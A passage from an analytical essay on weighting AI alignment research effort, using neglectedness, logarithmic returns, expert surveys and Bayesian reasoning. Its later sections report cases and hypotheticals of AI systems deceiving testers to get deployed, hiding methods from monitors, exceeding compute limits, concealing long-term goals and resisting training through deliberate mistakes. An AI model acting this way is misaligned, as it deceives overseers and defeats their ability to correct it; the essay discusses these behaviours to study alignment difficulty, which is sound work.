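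When we multiply the three ratios, the share solved and the proportional increase cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. Suppose solving a problem would remove a 10% risk of catastrophe, doubling the resources would solve 5% of the problem, and 500 people already work on it. One more person is a 0.2% increase, so they reduce the risk by 10% × 5% × 0.2%, or 1 in 100,000.

One forum commenter called it trivial that the ratios multiply to the quantity everyone wants, but thought the method was useful because the separate factors are easier to estimate and compare. That advantage depends on using the same definitions in every factor. *Against neglectedness* agrees with parts of the framework but criticises how 80,000 Hours defines solvability and neglectedness, and argues that it gives neglectedness too much weight.

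Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate because it requires a forecast. When 80,000 Hours replaced its earlier qualitative score with the effect of doubling the effort on a problem, it suggested that a doubling might reduce the damage by 10 to 100% where progress is easy, but by only 1% where it is slow. Someone's belief about how hard alignment is could easily move their estimate from one end of this range to the other.

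### One belief in all three factors

Take the earlier example of 550 people in prosaic work and 50 in foundational work. An observer who becomes convinced that alignment is hard might make three changes:

- Importance rises, because catastrophe is more likely if nobody does anything further. The observer raises the remaining risk from 1% to 20%.
- Tractability falls, because each step takes more work. A doubling of effort now removes 2% of the remaining risk, where the observer previously expected 20%.
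- Neglectedness rises, because the observer discounts most current work. The adjusted headcount is 575 in the easy world and 77.5 in the hard one, so a recruit with a weight of 1 adds 1.3% to the field instead of 0.17%.

The first two changes are legitimate, since they concern different questions about the same problem. With these invented numbers, they partly offset each other. Doubling effort would reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points in the easy world and 0.4 in the hard one, so it is twice as valuable if alignment is hard.

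The change to neglectedness needs more care. The count fell only because the observer lowered the weights, not because anyone left the field or the observer learned something new about who works in it. The lower weights also apply to new recruits.

#### When difficulty keeps people away

Difficulty can also reduce the actual number of people in a field by discouraging them from joining. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, though only a tiny number of institutes are trying to prevent its causes. One reason is that many scientists think prevention is very hard. 80,000 Hours therefore treats neglect as a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for staying away.

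Foundational work may be a similar case. Stuart Armstrong turned to experiments because he thought theory had gone as far as it could for now. If other theorists left for the same reason, the small number who remain is partly evidence that theory is hard to make progress on now. A donor can count theory as both neglected and hard without counting anything twice, because neglectedness raises the estimated value of funding it and difficulty lowers that value. A donor who credits theory for being neglected but ignores why people left would be making a mistake.

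A low count can also be a reason to think a problem is more tractable, because failure by a few people is weaker evidence of intractability than failure by many. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views: either every 100 person-years of useful work has a 10% chance of producing a breakthrough, or no breakthrough is possible. If 1,000 person-years have produced no breakthrough and all of that work was relevant, the chance that the problem is tractable falls to 26%. If only 100 of those person-years were relevant, it falls only to 47%.

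This reasoning works only if the observer had another reason for calling the rest of the work irrelevant. If they give research a low weight because it has not solved alignment, and then explain the lack of progress by saying that so little research was relevant, they are using the same failure as evidence for both claims.

### Why a uniform discount cancels

How the weights affect the value of a recruit depends on how returns diminish as a field grows. Cotton-Barratt argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. 80,000 Hours considers logarithmic returns the most likely pattern. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of effort brings the same benefit, whether it takes a field from 50 people to 100 or from 500 to 1,000.

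We can see why by assuming that the amount of work needed is equally likely to fall within any doubling across a wide range. The earlier estimates for problems on Olah's scale run from about 6,000 person-years, the low figure for P versus NP, to 3.7 million, the high figure for Apollo. That range contains a little over nine doublings, so if alignment could lie anywhere in it, each doubling of total useful effort has about an 11% chance of reaching the amount needed.

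Let B be the expected benefit and Q the quality-adjusted headcount, the weighted sum of everyone in the field. With logarithmic returns,

B = s × ln Q

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and s combines importance and tractability. A doubling of Q adds s × ln 2, or about 0.69s. Hiring one more person in work of kind i raises Q by their weight wᵢ, and the benefit rises by approximately

s × wᵢ / Q

The fraction wᵢ / Q is quality-adjusted neglectedness, the proportional increase in useful effort from one recruit. If an observer decides that everyone's work is worth a tenth as much as they had thought, the recruit's weight and Q both fall to a tenth of their previous values, and the fraction stays the same. Each person achieves less, but useful work is also scarcer, and with logarithmic returns these two effects cancel exactly.

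Only differences between kinds of work remain. In the 550/50 example, prosaic work has a weight of 1 in the easy world and 0.05 in the hard one, while foundational work has weights of 0.5 and 1, respectively.

| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted headcount | 575 | 77.5 |
| Value of one prosaic hire | 0.00174s | 0.00065s |
| Value of one foundational hire | 0.00087s | 0.0129s |
| Average hire, with the field's present mix | 0.00167s | 0.00167s |

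The bottom row is the same in both worlds because the weights of the 600 existing researchers always add up to Q. If 11 of every 12 recruits go into prosaic work, as in the existing field, the average recruit adds s/600 whatever the weights are. Discounting the headcount therefore moves value from recruits in one kind of work to recruits in the other, without making the average recruit more valuable.

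s can still differ between the worlds. With the invented risks above, s is twice as high in the hard world, so an average recruit is worth twice as much there. A foundational hire is worth about 30 times as much in the hard world as in the easy world, while a prosaic hire is worth about a quarter less. All of these values are lower if someone else would have done the work anyway.

### Discounting the field but not the recruit

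Someone who reads that almost nobody works on alignment may conclude that one more person would make an enormous difference. If they then fund a preference-tuning researcher, they are relying on a low count that excluded such researchers. The table shows the effect, in the hard world, of applying the discount to only one side of the calculation for a prosaic hire.

| What the observer discounts | Recruit's weight | Headcount | Increase in effort |
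|---|---|---|---|
| Both the recruit and the field | 0.05 | 77.5 | 0.065% |
| Only the field | 1 | 77.5 | 1.3% |
| Only the recruit | 0.05 | 600 | 0.008% |
| Neither | 1 | 600 | 0.17% |

An observer who discounts the existing field but not the new hire counts the hire as 1 instead of 0.05, which overstates its value twentyfold. Together with the changes to importance and tractability, this error would make a prosaic hire look about 15 times as valuable in the hard world as in the easy one, when it is worth less in the hard world.

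People who are sceptical of prosaic work can make the opposite mistake. If they give the recruit a weight of 0.05 but take the size of the field from a published nominal headcount, they underestimate the hire's value nearly eightfold, because they ignore how scarce useful work is if their view is right.

If we discount neither, we get the right value for an average recruit, but we overstate the value of a prosaic hire by a factor of about 2.6 and understate that of a foundational hire by a factor of nearly 8.

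In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner used a low count of alignment researchers to call for more. The count supports that call if the recruits do the work he considers missing. If they spread across the field in the same proportions as the people he discounted, the low count adds nothing to the case for recruiting them, and he would have to rely on importance, tractability and the nominal size of the field.

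### Using the same measure of effort throughout

80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, which is work by people deliberately trying to solve a problem. Indirect effort comes from people who help while doing something else. For ageing, 80,000 Hours thinks most progress has probably come from general biomedical research, which receives far more money than research on ageing itself.

Leaving out indirect effort makes a problem look more neglected, but 80,000 Hours corrects for this when estimating tractability. If most useful work happens indirectly, doubling the small direct effort will solve less of the problem, partly because other researchers have already tried many of the promising approaches. 80,000 Hours also allows a weighted measure of both kinds of effort, and expects roughly the same answer if people use that measure for both neglectedness and tractability.

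The hard world shows why. Treat the 50 foundational researchers as direct effort and the 550 prosaic researchers as indirect effort worth 27.5 people.

| Measure used | Benefit of a doubling | Existing effort | Benefit per foundational hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effort in both factors | 0.50s | 50 | 0.0100s |
| Weighted effort in both factors | 0.69s | 77.5 | 0.0089s |
| Weighted for tractability, direct for neglectedness | 0.69s | 50 | 0.0139s |

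The two consistent methods differ by about 11%. Both give less than the 0.0129s calculated earlier because they average over a whole doubling, and later hires add less than the first. The inconsistent method gives a result about 55% higher than the weighted method. The error is fairly small here because prosaic work contributes only 27.5 adjusted people. If indirect effort were worth 450 people, the same inconsistency would overstate the result tenfold.

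Importance also has to cover the same problem as the other two factors. 80,000 Hours warns that people can make a problem look more pressing by defining it narrowly. "Combating malaria", for instance, looks better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of the broader problem. Someone who uses the short list in *PSA* to measure neglectedness has chosen a narrow problem, direct work on aligning superintelligence, so they should include only the benefit of solving that problem. If they use the total risk from AI, which also includes misuse and failures of weaker systems, they credit a handful of groups with solving problems that other people work on.

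#### Comparisons with other fields

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, applied the same idea to comparisons between fields in a comment on Gavin Leech's model of academic safety work. He agreed with Leech that indirect contributions make AI safety less neglected than it looks, but pointed out that most other problems have indirect contributors too. These contributions are a reason to rank AI safety lower only if AI safety benefits more from them than other problems do. He expected the correction to be larger for fields that look very small. AI safety might therefore look less neglected compared with climate change, but perhaps not compared with global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most.

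Another commenter made a similar point about animal welfare. Many academics study animals, and some of their findings bear on which animals can suffer, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare is not neglected. Leech accepted that if indirect help were uniform across problems, it would not change their ranking. He still thought the absolute amount of help mattered, because safety researchers need to know whether thousands of capable people are about to join them.

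Todd's argument also applies to discounts. A donor who reduces the alignment headcount from 600 to 77.5 but uses a nominal headcount for biosecurity will make alignment look almost eight times as neglected, relative to biosecurity, as it otherwise would. Some biosecurity work may also do little to prevent the worst pandemics. Unless the donor applies the same scrutiny to both fields, the comparison will partly reflect how closely they examined each one.

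Another forum comment said that, under logarithmic returns, AI safety should receive ten times as many resources as biological risk if it is ten times as large a problem and equally tractable. Reducing every weight in one field by the same proportion would not change that division, because a given percentage increase in the field would still bring the same benefit.

### Risk reduction per doubling

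Forum users have discussed an explicit version of this model for careers in AI safety. In 2022 Jordan Taylor estimated one researcher's impact partly by dividing the whole field's chance of averting a disaster by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, whereas someone choosing a career needs to know what one more person adds. Halving a field of 1,000 researchers should reduce its chance of success by much less than half.

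The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of the field's cumulative quality-adjusted effort reduces the remaining risk by 5–10%. Cumulative effort is all the useful work people have done so far, measured in person-years, so a year of research adds to that total instead of to a current headcount. The commenter expected results similar to Taylor's, though a bit smaller. Taylor responded by adding a correction based on how much halving the community would matter.

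Both methods describe tractability using a proportional change in the field, so the cancellation doesn't require perfectly logarithmic returns. If someone estimates what a 1% increase in useful effort would achieve, and keeps that estimate fixed, a uniform discount cancels whatever the shape of the returns curve.

In the commenter's model, discounting past work can still raise importance, but by less. Suppose someone starts from the risk that would exist with very little alignment work and calculates how much the field has reduced it. If past work was worth a tenth as much as they thought, the field has completed about 3.3 fewer doublings. If each doubling cuts the remaining risk by 5%, that risk is about 19% higher than they calculated, and so is the value of another researcher. If each doubling cuts it by 10%, both are about 42% higher. These increases are justified, but they are much smaller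 than the tenfold increase from shrinking only the headcount. Someone who estimated today's risk directly, already believing that current work achieves little, should not add these increases.

#### A calculation from 2026

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) used the per-doubling model to decide whether to enter the field after university. He estimated that he would contribute about 1.7 quality-adjusted researcher-years before AGI arrived, against the field's total of about 15,000. At his default of 5% per doubling, his work would remove roughly one part in 120,000 of the risk, before discounting for the chance that someone else would do the same work.

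His quality adjustment accounts for experience, not relevance to superintelligence. Using data on Norwegian academics, he assumed new researchers produce 0.3 times the field's average output in their first two years, 0.7 times in the next two, and 0.8 times after that. Because he measures productivity against the field's average, the adjustment leaves the field's total unchanged. A weight for relevance could work the same way. In the hard world, the average researcher has a weight of about 0.13. Dividing each researcher's weight by that average gives 0.39 for a prosaic researcher and 7.7 for a foundational researcher, and the total is still 600.

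Hazem's main result was that a career in AI safety would do as much good as donating about $5 million a year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which mainly evaluates global health charities. A reader then found that he had attributed a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe to a forecasting group whose 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem left the article unchanged but said he could endorse it only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions.

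The figure of 5% per doubling has even less support. Hazem took it from the comment on Taylor's article and found no empirical basis for it. He thought this number almost entirely determines whether the whole field reduces the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points, and that it should be near zero for someone who considers current research useless against future systems. That person would already be counting their pessimism in tractability. Also lowering every weight by the same proportion would change nothing, but lowering only the recruit's weight would count the pessimism twice.

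### Where the discount does not cancel

A uniform discount matters when researchers must complete a fixed amount of relevant work by a deadline. Suppose alignment needs 6,000 person-years and superintelligence is 20 years away. The field then needs an adjusted headcount of 300 to finish in time. If all 600 researchers count fully, they will finish in 10 years, and the field needs no more recruits. If each counts for a tenth, they will need 100 years. The field would have to grow to 3,000 people to finish in time, or someone would have to delay superintelligence by 80 years.

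One recruit makes almost no difference in either case, but recruiting 2,400 people would decide the outcome in the second. The cancellation fails because the discount changes how far the field is from finishing, and therefore changes tractability. Uncertainty about how much work remains makes the benefit of growth smoother, so Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule can still be reasonable for problems of unknown difficulty. A discount matters again if it leaves the field far below the smallest amount of work that could plausibly be enough.

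A commenter on Taylor's article doubted that anyone could know the shape of this curve. One brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving alignment alone, while a large organisation built around that person might succeed. For someone who starts from a very low chance of success, seven doublings that each bring the same benefit would not be enough, but a hundred times as much talent might be if well organised. 80,000 Hours agrees that increasing returns may be common within organisations but expects diminishing returns across a whole problem area.

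#### Very small counts

The logarithmic formula also becomes unreliable when the adjusted headcount is close to zero. Soares estimated in 2022 that three to six people were doing the kind of theory he favoured. If only those people counted, one more researcher would increase useful effort by 17 to 33%, and under the formula, going from three people to six would be as valuable as going from 300 to 600. With no useful researchers, the formula gives no meaningful answer.

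80,000 Hours is reluctant to call any problem extremely neglected, since even obscure problems usually attract somebody. Unless a thorough search suggests otherwise, it assumes that people spend at least $1 million on a problem. A mathematical alternative is to use

B = s × ln(1 + Q/q)

where q is the amount of useful effort below which additional people add roughly equal amounts. One recruit is then worth about s × wᵢ / (q + Q). If q is 100 and all 600 people have a weight of 1, a recruit adds 0.00143s. If everyone has a weight of 0.1, a recruit adds only 0.00063s, less than half as much. The scarcity of useful work no longer makes up for how little each person achieves.

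#### Separate returns for each kind of work

The weighted headcount treats twenty people with a weight of 0.05 as a perfect substitute for one person with a weight of 1. Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, has argued that people focused on AI or biological risk pursue whole categories of work that the rest of the world does not try, and that this work "has its own diminishing returns curve". If so, adding ordinary research to the same total makes focused work look more crowded than it is.

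Prosaic and foundational work might likewise have separate curves, with a given proportional increase worth sₚ in prosaic work and s_f in foundational work. A prosaic hire would then add sₚ/550 and a foundational hire s_f/50. The weights disappear because each applies to a whole curve, so any belief about transfer has to affect sₚ or s_f instead. If sₚ and s_f are equal, a foundational hire is worth 11 times as much as a prosaic one, only because fewer people do foundational work. In the combined headcount for the hard world, the ratio was 20, and it would have stayed at 20 even if all 600 people had been doing foundational work.

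#### Work that may do harm

Two commenters on Hazem's article said that safety work could make things worse. Michael Dickens believed that much past safety research had been harmful because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the hard part of working on AI was making a positive difference at all, since even nonsensical work takes attention away from better work. Hazem suggested a 90% chance that doubling the field reduces the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8% per doubling, so a modest chance of harm on that scale would not change his conclusion much.

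Including harm in the headcount can overstate the value of a foundational hire. With the earlier weight of −0.05 for prosaic work, the hard-world headcount is only 22.5, so a foundational hire appears more than three times as valuable. That makes sense only if additional theory can undo the harm. If the harm is that AI arrives sooner, a theorist may be less valuable because they have less time to achieve anything. In that case, it is better to leave the harm out of the headcount and subtract it separately.

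Dickens was less sure about another possible harm, that empirical work on current models draws effort away from long-term research. In the hard world, each prosaic hire adds 0.05 to the adjusted headcount, and each theorist who switches to prosaic work subtracts 0.95. If one theorist switches for every 19 prosaic hires, the adjusted headcount stays the same.

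## Whether the weights can be measured without assuming the difficulty

Nearly every weight so far has been either invented or one person's judgement. To persuade people who disagree about alignment, a weight would have to rest on evidence both sides accept. Such evidence might come from past work, the opinions of researchers, or the behaviour of current models.

### Past effort

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley starts from his estimate of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of alignment work, with a middle value of 10,000. He finds when steam-engine safety and rocketry had received as much work, and considers how far each field had progressed by then.

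Steam-engine safety had received 10,000 person-years of work by the 1880s and was close to finished. Even around 1870, after 3,600 person-years, engineers had good safety valves, inspectors had been checking boilers for about a decade, and physicists knew the first two laws of thermodynamics. Dearnaley doubts that alignment has got that far. Rocketry had received 10,000 person-years by about 1950, and he thinks alignment is a little further along than rocketry was then. He therefore expects alignment to take more work than steam-engine safety but probably less than Apollo. He guesses that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if we leave out the detailed, less conceptual work that AI might soon do under supervision.

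The person-year figures come from chatbots, which disagreed about how much work alignment has received. When they could consult sources beyond McAleese's count, Claude gave ranges of 4,500–12,000 and 5,300–8,700, while ChatGPT gave 9,000–23,000 and 12,000–26,000. They differed mostly in how much they added for people McAleese had missed. Dearnaley found no clear reason for this and wondered whether one of them was deliberately answering badly. A rough check gives about 3,500 person-years, near the bottom of Dearnaley's range, if the field has 600 technical researchers and has always grown by 21% a year, as McAleese's figures suggest.

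These errors matter less because work on steam engines and rockets grew quickly. Moving from the lowest alignment estimate to the highest changes the matching date in rocketry by only about nine years.

#### Discounting the person-years

A more serious problem with the comparison is that Dearnaley could use hindsight for rocketry but not for alignment. For rocketry, he included foreign work that led to Apollo and left out the independent Soviet programme. Nobody yet knows which alignment work will contribute to a solution, so he counts all of it. He faced the same difficulty with P versus NP, where his figure of 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far depends mostly on how much credit to give neighbouring research that may never help solve it.

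Someone who thinks alignment needs one missing idea would say most of the 10,000 person-years don't count. At a weight of 0.05, only 500 remain. The table's dates for 500 person-years assume that people spread their work evenly over each of Dearnaley's historical periods.

| Weight | Useful person-years | When steam-engine safety had received as much | When rocketry had received as much |
|---|---|---|---|
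| 1 | 10,000 | 1880–1890 | About 1950 |
| 0.05 | 500 | About 1830–1855 | About 1937 |

With the lower weight, the rocketry comparison moves from the period when engineers were testing captured V-2s to about five years before the first successful V-2 flight. But an observer can't use the comparison to choose between the two rows without already knowing the weight.

The observer also has to decide how much of the field's progress counts toward solving the problem. Dividing the effort so far by the share solved gives an estimate of the total work needed.

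| Person-years counted | Share solved | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 500 | 10% | 5,000 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 2 million |

Discounting only the effort makes alignment look easier than steam-engine safety, which took at least 15,000 person-years, because so few useful person-years would have achieved so much. Discounting only the progress makes alignment look more than half as large as Apollo. If the observer discounts both equally, the weight cancels and the total is again 100,000, so a weight of 1 and a weight of 0.05 fit the same history equally well.

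Dearnaley's 10% also depends on an assumption about transfer. He measures progress in aligning language models and assumes that early superintelligence will either resemble a language model or be able to consult one. Someone who rejects this assumption would think he has estimated progress on a different problem. He calls the 10% a gut feeling, but it affects what he recommends. If the field keeps growing by about 20% a year, he expects alignment to be about 25% done in five years, and he wants growth of 50% a year to raise that to 40%. If alignment were only 0.5% done now, the faster growth would raise it to only 2%.

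Dearnaley's figures for steam engines also show why the share of work a group does is a poor guide to its importance. Boiler inspectors did about two thirds of the work, while the scientists who developed thermodynamics did about 4%. Yet he thinks engineers could not have made steam engines properly safe without most of thermodynamics. A headcount in 1880 would have consisted mostly of inspectors and would not have shown how much safety depended on the scientists.

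### Expert ratings

Another option is to ask researchers directly which work matters. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expert Survey*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that they describe as the first to rank technical research areas across AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers and received ratings from 53 between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who described their background were academics.

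Respondents chose one or more of 20 categories that matched their expertise. For each research area in a category, they gave their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Importance: solving the area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

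O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement by multiplying each area's average ratings. These are some of the areas closest to the kinds of work in an alignment headcount.

| Research area | Importance (number of raters) | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 | 3 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 | 6 |
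| Validating and applying interpretability | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 | 13 |
| Model organisms | 4.07 (14) | 3.86 | 22 |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 | 32 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 | 53 |
| Embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 | 59 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 | 69 |

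The ranking favours neither of the main camps. Evaluations do best, while theory and preference tuning are both in the lower half.

Turning these ratings into weights is harder. Rescaling the importance ratings from 1–5 to 0–1 gives 0.53 for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, 0.64 for embedded agency and 0.94 for evaluations of deception. The highest is less than twice the lowest, whereas the two weights in the hard world differ by a factor of 20. An area would need an average rating of about 1.2 to get a weight of 0.05, and no area averaged below 2. The scale measures how strongly people agree that solving a problem would make a significant difference, and two people who both answer 5 may disagree greatly about the size of that difference.

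Small samples make the ranking fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, which is about forecasting what AI systems will be able to do as they grow. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the area would have dropped to sixth place. Critch gave accountability 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, but all four accountability areas are missing from the ranking because too few people rated them.

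#### Whether ratings follow beliefs about difficulty

O'Brien and colleagues did not ask respondents how hard they think alignment is, so nobody can check directly whether pessimists and optimists rated the same areas differently. How much respondents disagreed about each area gives an indirect clue. Ratings varied least for evaluation, monitoring and detection, and most for building verifiable AI architectures. Feature and circuit analysis, which studies the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, had the second most varied ratings. Seven people rated its importance, and the published average of 3.43 and variance of 2.95 imply that at least two of them gave it the highest rating and at least one gave it the lowest.

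We would expect this pattern if beliefs about difficulty affected the ratings. Evaluations are useful whether alignment is easy or hard, while a new, verifiable architecture is worth most if developers cannot align current ones. But people who agree about the difficulty can still disagree about whether a line of research will succeed. Tractability ratings for verifiable architectures varied even more than importance ratings, which suggests that the raters disagreed partly about the chance of success. With so few raters, one or two people with unusual views could also produce a large variance.

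The wording of the statements also makes the ratings hard to use as weights. The importance statement is conditional on researchers solving the area's core challenges, so someone who considers interpretability hopeless could still give it a 5. An AI system far weaker than a superintelligence could kill 100 people, so respondents may not have been thinking about superintelligence. The two-year limit in the tractability statement counts against slow theoretical work, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may disadvantage long-term approaches.

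The ratings also depend on which experts are asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 66% were academics and 9% worked in AI safety. Fewer than half knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Most were unfamiliar with scalable oversight and with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. People who know these ideas tend to be safety researchers, who broadly accept them, so a sample restricted to them would probably contain too many people convinced by the pessimists' arguments. A broader sample would include many people who have never considered those arguments.

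An invented example shows how much the makeup of a panel could affect the weights. Suppose everyone agrees that prosaic work deserves a weight of 1 in an easy world and 0.05 in a hard one, but optimists put the chance of an easy world at 80% and pessimists put it at 10%. Optimists would then give prosaic work an overall weight of 0.81, and pessimists would give it 0.145. The average weight from a panel of 40 optimists and 13 pessimists would be 0.65. With 13 optimists and 40 pessimists it would be 0.31, about half as much, even though nobody has changed their mind.

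Future surveys could reduce this problem by asking for a weight at each level of difficulty and, separately, how likely each level is, so that respondents don't have to combine two judgements in one answer. If optimists and pessimists gave similar weights for the same level, their disagreement would be about the probabilities, but if their weights differed, they would also disagree about what the research can do. Respondents would have to imagine levels of difficulty they think are unlikely, which people often do badly.

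### The behaviour of current models

Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios may look optimistic until very powerful systems exist, so good behavior in earlier models may not show that alignment is easy. Anthropic would treat the failure of safety techniques as evidence of such a scenario, but that failure might come only once systems are dangerous. It also thinks the signs may be "sudden and hard to spot", so it intends to assume that it may be in such a scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't.

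Good behaviour is weak evidence in that case. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds of one hypothesis over another by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. Suppose current models have a 90% chance of behaving well if alignment is easy, and an 80% chance if alignment is hard but the trouble appears only later. Good behaviour then multiplies the odds that alignment is easy by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Someone who started at even odds would lower their probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 47%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 25 independent results of this kind, and results from successive models trained in similar ways are far from independent.

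A third possibility is a hard world in which problems appear early. The starting probabilities and the chances of good behaviour are again invented.

| World | Starting probability | Chance that current models behave well | Probability if they do | Probability if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 90% | 45% | 10% |
| Hard, with early problems | 33% | 30% | 15% | 70% |
| Hard, with no early problems | 33% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

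Good behaviour makes the easy world more likely, but it also raises the probability of the hard world with no early problems from 33% to 40%. It is mainly evidence against the world in which early problems would have warned developers. Bad behaviour makes the hard world with no early problems less likely.

The expected weight for prosaic work changes surprisingly little with how models behave. If that work has a weight of 1 in the easy world, 0.5 in the hard world with early problems and 0.05 in the hard world without them, its expected weight starts at 0.52. It rises to 0.55 if models behave well and falls to 0.46 if they don't. An observation can therefore change someone's view of the difficulty a lot without changing the headcount much.

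Good behaviour also leaves probability at both ends of the difficulty scale. Dearnaley describes a similar shape in the curve Olah drew for Anthropic's views, with its main peak between the steam engine and Apollo and a smaller one around "impossible". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger says his view is still close to that curve.

#### What each level of difficulty predicts

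More specific observations can be much more informative. Martin's *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes the failures to expect from systems at each level of his scale.

| Level | How a system fails | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | It pursues a slightly wrong goal and makes no attempt to hide it | Correct each mistake as it appears |
| 4–5 | It misbehaves only when it expects nobody to notice immediately | Improve supervision |
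| 6 | It hides a long-term goal and waits | Examine its internal computations |
| 7 | It resists attempts to train the goal away | Study it while they can still contain it |
| 8–10 | It defeats methods that worked on weaker systems | Solve the problem in advance, if that is possible |

To illustrate the lowest levels, Martin uses a real automated researcher that openly tried to get round limits on its computing use and download unauthorised software. Its developers noticed. In a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, agents disguised forbidden methods from a monitor, which looks more like level 4.

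Apollo Research saw more deliberate deception from OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. The model reasoned that it should choose the strategy its testers wanted so that they would deploy it and it could then pursue its own goal. Martin's follow-up treats this as limited evidence, because the testers told the model to put that goal above everything else and left out many ordinary safeguards. The same reasoning in a normally trained model, without such an instruction, would be much stronger evidence of a higher difficulty level.

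Researchers could look for level 4 or 5 by comparing a model's honesty on questions they can check now with its honesty on questions they can check only later. For example, they could ask for economic forecasts and see a year later whether the errors tended to flatter the people who asked. A model at level 4 or 5 might fail this test, as Martin's hypothetical Helper would, but a model at level 6 would answer honestly because a lie would eventually expose it. Passing is evidence against levels 4 and 5 but doesn't separate levels 1 to 3 from level 6.

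Offering the model a chance to misbehave may not separate them either. Martin imagines a system that produces excellent factory schedules while secretly studying the factory's network. It ignores small opportunities because it is waiting for a large one. Researchers would have to look inside such a system to detect it.

The value of looking inside a model depends on how well the tools work. Suppose an interpretability tool finds 90% of the hidden goals that researchers plant in model organisms and falsely flags 5% of models without one. If it finds nothing in a new model, the odds shift against a hidden goal by a factor of 0.95 / 0.1, or 9.5. That is as much evidence as about 19 of the ordinary good results in the earlier example. But if goals that arise by themselves are harder to detect than planted ones, and the tool finds only 30% of them, the factor falls to about 1.4. Researchers can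 measure the 90% directly, but to estimate how well the tool detects natural goals, they have to judge whether a method carries over, which is the question they were trying to answer.

Resistance to training at level 7 should produce different evidence. In another of Martin's examples, a chess system has a hidden goal of keeping as many pawns as possible. Whenever training pushes it towards sacrificing pawns, it makes deliberate mistakes elsewhere so that training corrects those instead. Researchers could look for a habit that survives repeated training against it while the model gets worse at something unrelated.

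In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith expects experiments to provide the evidence about scheming that is most informative and most likely to bring people to agree. That seems right for the middle levels of difficulty, where the hypotheses predict different results in systems that people can still study safely. But Martin expects the resources needed to verify alignment to rise exponentially with difficulty. High scores on truthfulness benchmarks are enough at the bottom of the scale, but near the top even long, realistic simulations combined with interpretability may give false reassurance.

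#### Whether fixes last

Levels 8 to 10 are the hardest to recognise in advance. Martin imagines a company that spends years preventing deception in systems up to human level, then uses the same methods on a more advanced system, which has learned to defeat them. Until then, the company's researchers would have seen problems appear in weaker systems and fixes work, as they would expect at level 6 or 7.

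The best evidence for the weights would come from tracking whether each fix keeps working over several generations of models. If 80% of fixes still worked after each new generation, 33% would still work after five generations and 11% after ten. A technique could then get a weight of 0.33 for a superintelligence five generations away, based on a record that people with different views could check. Anthropic's chat-based safety training, which was no longer enough once its models became agents, would count as a failed fix.

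Using this weight for superintelligence still requires assuming that the last step will resemble the earlier ones. Given the same data, someone who sees a 20% chance of a sudden jump that breaks every existing technique would lower the weight to 0.26, while someone who sees a 90% chance would lower it to 0.03. The record could narrow their disagreement if they expected different results before the jump. For instance, a pessimist might predict that fixes will start failing more often as models approach human ability in AI research, and an optimist that fixes will keep working 80% of the time. Developers could test those predictions before anyone builds a superintelligence.

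## Choosing between kinds of work when the difficulty is unknown

Donors and researchers have to choose what to support long before anyone can show how hard alignment is. Cotton-Barratt contrasts problems of unknown difficulty with giving every child a laptop, which would also be hard but whose cost people could estimate fairly well. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the cost of solving it is also unknown, so every funding decision contains an implicit guess. Averaging the headcounts for a world where alignment is easy and one where it is hard gives the wrong number for deciding whom to hire, even though it makes the guess explicit and is simple to report.

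### Why an averaged headcount misleads

In the earlier example of 550 people in prosaic work and 50 in foundational work, the adjusted headcount (Q) is 575 in the easy world and 77.5 in the hard one. At even odds, the average is about 326. But with logarithmic returns, a recruit's value is proportional to 1/Q, so that is the quantity to average:

½ × (1/575 + 1/77.5) ≈ 0.0073

This is about 2.4 times 1/326. A recruit is worth much more where useful researchers are scarce, so the hard world affects the answer more than its 50% probability suggests. For a recruit with a weight of 1 in both worlds, a headcount of 137 gives the right value.

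Most recruits have different weights in the two worlds. The correct method is to divide each weight by the headcount in the same world, then average the results. The table compares this method with the shortcut, assuming that s, which combines importance and tractability, is the same in both worlds.

| Method | Prosaic hire | Foundational hire | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight divided by average headcount | 0.00161s | 0.00230s | 1.4 |
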